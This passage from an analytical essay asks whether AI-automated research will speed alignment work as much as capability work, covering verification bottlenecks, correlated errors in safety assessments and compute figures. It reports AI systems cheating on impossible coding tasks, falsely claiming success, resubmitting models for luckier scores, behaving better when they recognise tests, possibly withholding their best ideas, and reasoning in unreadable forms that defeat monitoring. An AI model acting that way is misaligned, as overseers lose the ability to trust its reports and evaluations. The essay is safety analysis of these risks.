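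Soares worries about long chains of steps in which researchers work out what they should be trying to do. None of the experiments included such a step, because people had defined the goal and the score in advance. The agents could find more original ways to pursue these goals when asked. AI judges rated the novelty of their winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues allowed only more surprising proposals, the ratings rose to 64 and 66, and in audits the model became safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

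The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence either way about whether AI could shorten a long chain of conceptual steps. A direct test would be to have agents work for weeks on a problem with no score, such as what it means for a model to have a goal, and then check whether later work depended on their answer. People would also need a way to tell whether that answer was right.

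## When a fast research result counts as safety knowledge

People may need a month to confirm a result that an AI system produces in an afternoon. In the hazard model, safety knowledge is whatever lowers the hazard of later AI systems. A research result does this only if it is correct, developers use it, and it still holds for stronger models. Gan assumes the first two conditions in his safety yield and represents the third with his knowledge-loss term.

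Research can fail on any of these conditions. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems that do research, notes that these systems may write code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. A training method may work but cost too much to use in a released model. A method from Wen and colleagues did well on a small model but made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety results stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. Under that rule, results become safety knowledge only as fast as other teams can test them.

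### When checking sets the pace

Suppose a laboratory's reviewers can check 20 results a month, half of all results are correct, and the checks never go wrong. The table shows what happens as AI researchers produce results faster.

| Results produced per month | Results checked | Correct results confirmed | Results left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
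| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 980 |

If the laboratory starts at 10 results a month, producing ten or even a hundred times as many only doubles the number it confirms. Once it produces more than 20 a month, it can confirm more only by checking faster, hiring reviewers or getting better at choosing what to check. If it could pick out results that were 80 percent likely to be correct, the same reviewers would confirm 16 a month.

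Reviewers could also check every result more briefly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the review time for each falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. Suppose that half of a laboratory's 100 monthly results are wrong, that a full check catches 90 percent of errors, and that a check in a fifth of the time catches 30 percent. Full checks on 20 results let through 10 correct results and 1 wrong one. Quick checks on all 100 let through 50 correct results and 35 wrong ones, so 41 percent of the accepted results are wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in a search for better products, but in safety research, one of the 35 wrong results could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

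Academic publishing is already under strain. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Scientists accepted 43 percent of review invitations in 2018 but 22 percent in 2024, according to industry data cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026).

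Achim, an economist at the University of York, also presents a model in which making research easier to produce can eventually reduce verified knowledge. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but a journal editor sees only how ambitious it looks. When ambitious work is hard to produce, weak researchers don't bother to imitate it. As it gets easier, they do, and the editor has to demand ever broader papers to tell weak researchers from strong ones. Broader papers take longer to review, and reviewers find less of value in them, so they volunteer less time. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge. An AI company that runs its own research agents doesn't have rival authors to screen, so the model fits it only loosely. But the company too can no longer take a polished paper as a sign of careful work.

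The amount of checking also depends on how the research is structured. A person who spent one working day on each of the 1,601 training methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would need more than six years. But an automatic score eliminated most of the methods, so people needed to look closely only at the few best. Checking a broad search this way takes people little work if the score is trustworthy.

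If a research result depends on ten steps that are each 90 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only 35 percent. If AI researchers take a day over each step and then wait a week for a person to check it, the ten steps take 80 days instead of 10. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests letting automated research run ahead while people evaluate it and intervene only when they find a problem. With ten reviewers working at once, the work would then take 17 days if every step was correct. If step three was wrong, the researchers would learn this on day 10, redo it and the later steps, and finish on day 25.

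### How a safety assessment can be wrong without sabotage

These examples assume that a reviewer with enough time can recognize an error. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this often isn't true in alignment. They worry that AI systems doing the research could, without intending to deceive, convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe.

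They describe AI development as a sequence of agents. Developers build Agent 0 and confirm that it is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1. This work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. People delegate more of the research at each stage. The plan relies on each agent being only slightly more capable than the one before, so that aligning it is within the earlier agent's ability.

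The assessment has to be *calibrated*, meaning that of all the models assessors consider 99 percent likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 should be safe. Small errors grow over the sequence. If each of ten agents independently has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 90 percent. If the true figure for each agent is 95 percent, that chance falls to about 60 percent. Each assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the next agent.

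Bowkis and colleagues write about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, sabotage by a scheming agent and failure to find any solution. If no solution were found, developers would at least know that they had failed.

Such errors come from what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Writing code for an experiment is not fuzzy, since people can test whether it works. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge. Deciding what an honesty test reveals about a model's real goals is both fuzzy and hard to judge. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence like this because they cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Even in routine work, an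 agent that looks for bad behavior has to make such decisions when it chooses which behaviors to test for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Human researchers make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. An agent that learns from human approval learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later agents may rely on concepts that people cannot follow. If agents also start to invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

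Models already produce false results. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People caught these errors, so they are little evidence of how many go unnoticed.

Scientists have usually recovered from bad judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an "aether", until experiments and Einstein's special relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get to try again, because the event that exposes their mistake could be the release of a misaligned model. This argument is much weaker for today's systems, since a mistake about a weak model does limited damage and researchers can learn from it. It gets stronger as models approach the point where a single failure would be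 irreversible.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers initially think an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a test that a non-scheming agent is three times as likely to pass as a scheming one, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds against scheming are now 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000 to 1.

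Now suppose the shared theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent passes the tests as easily as a non-scheming one. For every 100 non-scheming agents that pass all ten tests, about 10 scheming agents also pass. The probability that this agent is scheming is therefore 10/110, or about 9 percent.

Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave that figure at 9 percent. A study that cut the chance of the theory being false to 1 percent would lower the figure to about 1 percent. Fast AI researchers therefore help only if somebody notices the shared assumption and they test it.

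Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be related because AI researchers share training data and often the same parameters, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Asking more models for their opinion helps little, because their agreement is not independent evidence. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes this point about peer review by AI. Having an agent pick out the few most important papers doesn't help much either, because people then have to trust its choice. How errors are related can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

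Some readers of the paper expect people to react by trusting AI research less. A million AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. This lower trust would avoid much of the overconfidence but also cancel much of the gain in speed.

### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They consider two approaches and find open problems with both.

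One approach is *generalization*, in which developers train an agent on a task they can check and hope the skill carries over to one they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it learns to design better ones. But the agent will learn nothing about honesty that the existing tests fail to measure. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which they could not do in the first place.

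The other is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. Most versions divide a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until the dispute comes down to a point a person can decide. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to real models. Existing methods also lack a way to recombine the answers when their errors are related.

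Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have far less to check. A separate agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would indicate how much of the original those studies captured. Safety engineers can also use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on each other. These diagrams can include only dependencies that somebody has thought of.

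Researchers could test whether these methods help non-experts correctly answer questions that normally require an expert. They could also have one team plant errors in a set of papers for another team to find. Such experiments would replace the invented 90 and 30 percent detection rates above with measured ones, at least for errors that people know how to plant.

### Judging the work and trusting its source

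Carlsmith is more optimistic in his essay. His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a system.

He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by reading it, while other people can ask about the professors who wrote it. Most evaluation uses both methods. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could more easily invent it.

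Reviewers can normally assume that a colleague was trying to get the research right. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system, so they must either check its work more thoroughly or learn more about how it behaves. Developers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. The results would give some evidence of how it will do on problems beyond their own ability. They could also study its internal workings for signs of deception.

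How well people can check the work depends on the field. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is easiest when a number goes up or down, as with the benchmark scores in the automated experiments of 2026. It is harder in ordinary sciences such as biology, where people have to interpret experiments, but these fields have a good record of reaching agreement. He worries most about what he calls *conceptual research*, where people can't settle a question with experiments or mathematics and can only think and argue about it. Examples include philosophy and some alignment research, such as work on threats that nobody can yet test for.

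Alignment experts disagree for years about such questions. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement spent a decade arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both were honest.

This matters for Soares's long chains of theoretical work, but not all theory is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. General relativity, one of Soares's examples, took years of solitary thought, yet other scientists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A theory of alignment that made testable predictions would be easier to evaluate than one that only seemed persuasive. If theory is slow to evaluate, fast thinking helps less. The theoretical project in the earlier example ran 14.5 times as fast because review took 5 percent of its time. If review took 30 percent, the project would run 3.2 times as fast, and 25 years of work would take about eight.

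### Carlsmith's reasons for hope

Carlsmith thinks most of the research needed to build a trustworthy AI researcher is empirical. Alignment researchers have advantages over biologists here because they can see and change everything inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the general problem of evaluating AI work, since they want AI systems to cure diseases and plan businesses.

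Automated empirical research could then make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether debate between AI systems helps people find them. They could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also test forecasting methods on a simulated society, where they can run the simulation forward and observe what happens.

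He attaches three conditions. People must learn to evaluate the research, including the parts they cannot test. They must prevent AI systems from scheming or get good work from them even if they scheme. They must also provide enough time, data, compute and staff. Data may be a particular problem because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work. He thinks holding back capabilities is extremely important even if the automation succeeds.

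Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into one judgment. But he notes that nuclear and aerospace engineers do this too, and he is cautiously optimistic that an AI researcher at the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues consider much later agents in the sequence, whose research people may not understand. People might therefore be right to trust the first automated alignment researcher and still have no reliable way to assess its successors.

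### A researcher with other aims

So far, the AI systems doing this research have made only honest mistakes or tried too hard to please. A misaligned system might deliberately distort its results or withhold its best ideas. Withholding may be harder to detect, because reviewers would find nothing wrong with the work they received and would attribute the lack of better ideas to the difficulty of the field.

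Carlsmith accepts that this possibility undermines some of his optimism. Physics and biology have a good record of correcting errors, but their researchers have mostly been trying to find the truth, and nobody knows how well that correction would work if a brilliant colleague had other aims. An AI system might also do honest work in biology and poor work in alignment, so its success in biology would be weaker evidence about its alignment work.

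One reply is that the first AI systems capable of this research may not scheme. A system that runs an interpretability experiment doesn't obviously need long-term goals of its own or a detailed understanding of its situation. Soares, who is less hopeful, broadly endorses the view that some research requires a mind to keep asking what it is really trying to achieve, and that this questioning could change its aims. Carlsmith observes that such arguments imply strong predictions about which science non-scheming systems will be unable to do, so experience should help settle the matter.

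If scheming occurs, developers might detect it and train it away, with help from weaker AI systems. As a last resort, they could use suspect systems only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until they have built systems they can trust. Carlsmith finds this option scary and says developers should first look for a different plan. Limiting the work this way would also exclude most conceptual research, for which thorough checks don't exist.

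Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on milder misconduct. They found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they finally reported came from a cheating attempt. But they caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show that the same monitoring would catch a determined saboteur.

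### Checks that computers can carry out

Mathematical proof is the easiest case, because a computer can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones far faster than a mathematician could. AI systems can also help check ordinary written proofs. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that AI found subtle flaws in advanced work on cryptography. But a proof that a training method gives a model "the intended goals" depends on a mathematical definition of those goals, and Carlsmith points out that formal methods can't establish whether such a definition captures what people meant.

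Replication is already partly automated. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that matches the claims in an AI-written paper to its code and reruns the experiments. This can catch a false report of what happened, but a rerun repeats any flaw in the design. Leaving replication entirely to AI also seems premature. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams that used AI as an assistant scored 91 percent, and teams led by AI scored about 37 percent. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that current research agents are not good enough at finding where research exploits a flawed measure.

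Correct predictions of hidden results are harder to fake. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, writing up each method before it was scored kept an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. But once the researchers had used their secret benchmark to choose which methods to test further, it was no longer an independent test of those methods, so the methods needed separate audits. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments will use up hidden tests quickly, and people or trusted AI systems will have to keep making new ones.

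Sampling can reduce the remaining work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that reviewers audit a sample of claims and publish the error rates. If a reviewer checks 50 random claims out of 1,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 6 percent. That still allows for nearly 60 wrong claims, which may be acceptable in a reference work but not in a safety assessment that fails if one crucial claim is false.

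### Checks that need people or time

People still have to decide what to measure and what the measurements imply about a model's goals. Automated researchers have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that some failures will be too new or too rare to have one. They suggest training an AI system to predict the failures of each generation of models from what developers knew about earlier ones. Past generations would provide the training examples, but each new test of the system would have to wait until developers built another generation.

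Other questions can be answered only by observing systems in use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, but a laboratory could do so before release. Whether good behavior in tests carries over to real work is harder to establish in advance. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 months of use, a developer needs about 3,000 months of use without a failure. A thousand copies could provide this evidence in three months, if their failures are independent and don't take longer than that to appear.

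## Whether safety and capability research speed up equally

In Gan's hazard model, faster research can raise or lower risk, depending mainly on r, the speed-up of safety research relative to that of capability research. Lermen (2026) expects this ratio to be low. In his position paper, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, he argues that automation will accelerate capability research much more than alignment research, a difference he calls *asymmetric speedup*. He gives reasons to expect this asymmetry but doesn't measure it.

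### Scores that a model can fake

A computer can score much of capability research. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real software problems and runs tests on its solutions. Lermen notes that the strongest publicly reported model solved about 20 percent of the problems when the benchmark came out in 2024, and that several models had passed 85 percent by early 2026. Such scores let researchers quickly see whether a change worked, and they let the training process reward a model each time its answer passes.

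Lermen argues that alignment research mostly lacks scores like these, because honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) are hard to define. This seems too strong for known failures, since Chen and colleagues found benchmarks for ten of them and their agents made fast progress. But alignment scores are easier to fake. A model can't fake the ability to solve a programming problem, but a deceptive model can behave honestly whenever it recognizes a test.

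Models often recognize tests. Needham and colleagues, whom Lermen cites, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. In audits of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model mentioned in about 1 percent of transcripts that it might be in a test, but researchers found signs of this awareness inside the model in 29 percent. When they suppressed the internal signal, misbehavior rose modestly, so the ordinary tests had probably made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

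Capability scores can mislead too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, warns that test questions taken from public websites may leak into a model's training data. Customers will soon notice if a model can't do what its scores suggest, but they may not notice if it behaves well only when it expects to be watched. Chan and colleagues say that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities, because models that hide misbehavior make progress on safety harder to assess.

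Lermen adds that alignment research has to answer conceptual questions that capability research does not, such as what an AI system should do when the people it serves give conflicting instructions. Carlsmith's worry about evaluating conceptual research applies here, because automated researchers may produce answers long before anyone can tell which are right.

### Failures that nobody can repeat

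Geoffrey Irving, who runs research at the nonprofit Resolution and was formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed alignment on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. The podcast's summary of the interview describes another asymmetry. If a capability experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

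Faster research helps much less when researchers get only one attempt. Suppose a new method has a 50 percent chance of working, and AI researchers can make ten independent attempts in the time people need for one. If failures are harmless, the chance that at least one attempt works rises from 50 to 99.9 percent. If the first failure is irreversible, the chance stays at 50 percent.

Failures in most alignment experiments can be recovered from, because the models are too weak to do serious harm. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried about 1,600 methods, and the failed ones did no damage. The irreversibility argument applies to the release of a very capable system, where researchers have to rely on what they learned from weaker ones. Fast research can still help by providing more evidence from weaker systems, if that evidence carries over to the more capable one.

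Irving doubts that it will carry over automatically. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human ability, and all current evidence comes from before that point. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022, which was trained mostly to answer factual questions and had learned to avoid racist answers. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. That failure was easy to see and correct, but a similar one might be hard to detect or fix in a system more capable than its developers.

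### Institutions that keep their pace

Chan and colleagues also argue that human institutions may not speed up along with AI. Institutions already take years to understand a new technology and decide how to respond. If AI progress accelerates, governments may hastily adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

Waiting for outside institutions delays the use of safety results more than it delays the research itself. A company can use a better training method as soon as its own staff accept it, whether the method makes a model more capable or more honest. But a safety measure that rival companies also have to adopt may need a standard or a law.

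Capability research also depends on slow institutions. Companies need permits and electricity for data centers, and people still review much of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the company uses AI in its own research, mentions that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Chan and colleagues think acceleration could also help by drawing political attention to AI and prompting reforms. It is plausible that institutions will hold back safety research more than capability research, but nobody has compared the delays in the two fields.

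### Open-ended research is hard in both fields

Capability researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and what would count as an answer, and benchmark scores don't help much with that. If AI systems are bad at these decisions, that should hold back capability research too.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems are bad at open-ended research. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

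The original authors rejected both AI-written papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

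Feedback didn't help much. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures.

The study has only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. It also provides little evidence about capability research. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Neither project mainly aimed to make AI more capable, and the first is arguably safety research. The results support the view that open-ended research is hard for current agents, but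 they don't show that this difficulty slows safety and capability research equally.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most of it doesn't. It says that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, capability research can advance a long way without the judgment that agents lack. Alignment could do the same only if it too can advance mainly by finding and fixing failures. Soares and the defenders of a "craft" of alignment disagree about whether it can.

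The agents' judgment may also improve. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which one of its researchers had made a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Models seem to be getting better at spotting a bad direction, which should be useful in both safety and capability research.

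### Shared work does not guarantee equal speed

Safety and capability researchers both mostly write code and run experiments. AI agents have now done this work in alignment and in the two topics Kirgis and colleagues studied. An AI system that gets better at coding will therefore speed up both fields.

The relative speed r can still fall. In an invented example, both fields spend 80 percent of their time on shared work and 20 percent on judging ideas and results. Clear scores let capability researchers judge twice as fast, while safety researchers judge at their old pace. The next table applies the earlier rule for combining speed-ups in research projects.

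| Speed-up of shared work | Capability research | Safety research | Relative speed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 0.83 |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.6 times | 0.64 |
| 100 times | 9.3 times | 4.8 times | 0.52 |

As the shared work gets faster, it takes up less of the total time, so the difference in judgment matters more. In the baseline version of Gan's model, the first row would slightly lower the probability of catastrophe, and the last row would slightly raise it. Evidence from early automation, when coding still takes most of the time, could therefore make the two fields look more equal than they will be later.

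### Whether safety research needs less compute

If chips limit how fast AI researchers can work, the field that needs fewer chips per result has an advantage. Capability researchers often have to show that an idea still works in a very large training run, while safety researchers can sometimes change a model's behavior with very little data. According to Anthropic, the best training set in the test where Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 had just over 2,000 examples.

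This is real evidence, but it comes from failures that already had benchmarks. The method from the earlier weak-to-strong experiment was also cheap to find, but it made no measurable difference to a production model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered the weak-to-strong problem unusually well suited to automation and thought most alignment problems were much harder to define and measure.

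In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute and about 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

These two figures suggest that safety work relies more heavily on AI researchers than the company's other research does. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of research compute that week, 40 of them for AI-driven work. Safety would have used 6 of the 100 units and 4.8 of the 40, so 80 percent of its compute would have been AI-driven. For all other research, the figure would have been 35.2 out of 94, or 37 percent. The 40 is hypothetical, but changing it would still leave safety's AI-driven proportion about twice as high as that of other research.

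That doesn't mean safety research is moving faster. The figures measure spending in a single week, and the boundary of "safety work" is unclear. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the compute as going toward safety monitoring. If much of that compute ran AI monitors that watch other AI systems, it would have added little to safety knowledge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Such research needs little compute but is also harder to speed up with AI.

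### Whether a small field has more easy gains left

Alignment has far fewer researchers than capability research, so adding the same number of AI researchers to each would expand alignment much more. The older estimate mentioned above was 300 people in alignment and 100,000 in capability research. If companies added AI researchers equivalent to 20,000 people and divided them in the same proportion as Anthropic's compute, with 6 percent going to safety, safety research would grow from 300 to 1,500 researchers, five times as many, while capability research would grow from 100,000 to 118,800, about 1.2 times as many.

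If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 3/4, safety research would run 3.3 times as fast and capability research 1.14 times as fast, for a relative speed of 2.9. This is the most encouraging calculation for safety, but it assumes that AI systems are equally good at both kinds of research and that more researchers can speed up alignment. If a long chain of dependent steps limits alignment progress, the extra 1,200 researchers would make little difference.

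There is no direct evidence that alignment has more easy discoveries left. Irving thinks adding safety researchers at AI companies already brings diminishing returns, and he urges many of them to move to governments or nonprofits. He thinks alignment theory is badly underexplored, because companies have succeeded by experimenting without much theory.

Theory may also be unusually easy to automate, according to the podcast's summary. Models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. This partly contradicts Lermen's picture, since a proof is at least as easy to score as a program. Automating these tasks still leaves the problem of finding the right definitions. Resolution, which plans to work this way, hasn't yet shown that it can produce useful safety results quickly.

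### Spillovers between the fields

In practice, safety and capability research contribute to each other, although the discussion so far has treated their speeds as separate. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. This technique also made chatbots much more useful. Reducing hallucinations likewise makes a model both safer and a better product. Wen and colleagues measured success in their weak-to-strong experiment by how accurately a model performed a task, so a better method for supervising models also got more ability out of them.

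Capability research helps safety mainly by providing better AI researchers and tools. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that help people oversee other AI systems, and suggest that AI forecasting could warn of attacks with biological or chemical weapons. If forecasting were easier to automate than the dangerous capability, faster AI research would improve defenses at every stage.

A simple calculation shows how spillovers affect the relative speed. Suppose a fraction p of capability progress comes from safety research, and a fraction q of safety progress comes from capability research. If capability research itself becomes c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, the overall speed-ups are

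capability: (1 − p) × c + p × s

safety: (1 − q) × s + q × c.

Let p be 5 percent and q be 30 percent, again as invented figures. If capability research becomes ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, capability progress becomes 9.75 times as fast and safety progress 6.5 times as fast. The speed of safety progress relative to capability progress is then 0.67, compared with 0.5 without spillovers, so spillovers offset part of the disadvantage safety has from being harder to automate.

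Spillovers also make it harder for safety progress to outpace capability progress. If safety research alone became five times as fast, safety progress would speed up 3.8 times and capability progress 1.2 times, so safety's speedup relative to capabilities would be 3.2 times instead of 5. A company that wants the most benefit from automated alignment research should therefore favor projects that don't also make its models more capable, although its customers would value those projects least.

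Some spillovers from capability research are harmful. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which developers can monitor for signs of bad intentions. Lermen warns that an AI researcher looking for efficiency might switch to methods in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read. That would make the model more capable but prevent this kind of monitoring. Capabilities also spread from harmless areas to dangerous ones. Lermen cites Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained open models on a leading model's harmless answers about chemistry and found that the open models also improved at dangerous chemistry. In such cases, part of q is negative.

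### What AI companies have measured

The most striking published speed-up comes from a small test that Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

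The number 52 measures how much faster a program runs after Claude has worked on it. It depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between the two models is more informative. Anthropic cautions that the result is not a real-world training speed-up, and it is not a speed-up of research either. The task had a fixed goal and a clear score, and Lermen would expect AI to do best on this kind of task.

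Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

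Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude's 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, the company would work 1.35 times as fast, but it would get no faster if people had to spend all the time saved on checking. Anthropic includes safety work in its AI research and development, so the published total may obscure a difference between safety and capability research.

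Staff estimates come closer to measuring research speed. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because software developers in earlier studies overestimated how much AI helped them. It did not publish separate answers for safety and capability teams.

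More output per person does not necessarily mean faster progress either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may have to automate more of their research just to maintain the current pace, for instance because ideas get harder to find. It also notes that much of the evidence comes from researchers at AI companies, who have incentives to emphasize how much AI helps them.

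### A common yardstick

No published study appears to have measured the speed-up of both safety and capability research using the same method. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes more generally that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Anthropic's breakdown of compute covers both fields but measures only spending.

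Comparing results from separate studies doesn't show whether AI speeds up safety and capability research equally. Claude made training code 52 times as fast, and agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in the weak-to-strong experiment, but neither number measures how long people would have needed for the same result. Even if both did, the two tasks might not be typical of their fields.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track progress in automating safety research relative to capability research. The easiest ways to do this are to test models on tasks from both fields and to survey staff by team. A randomized experiment comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams would be more reliable but much more expensive. They also note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and evaluators need more tasks specific to safety research.

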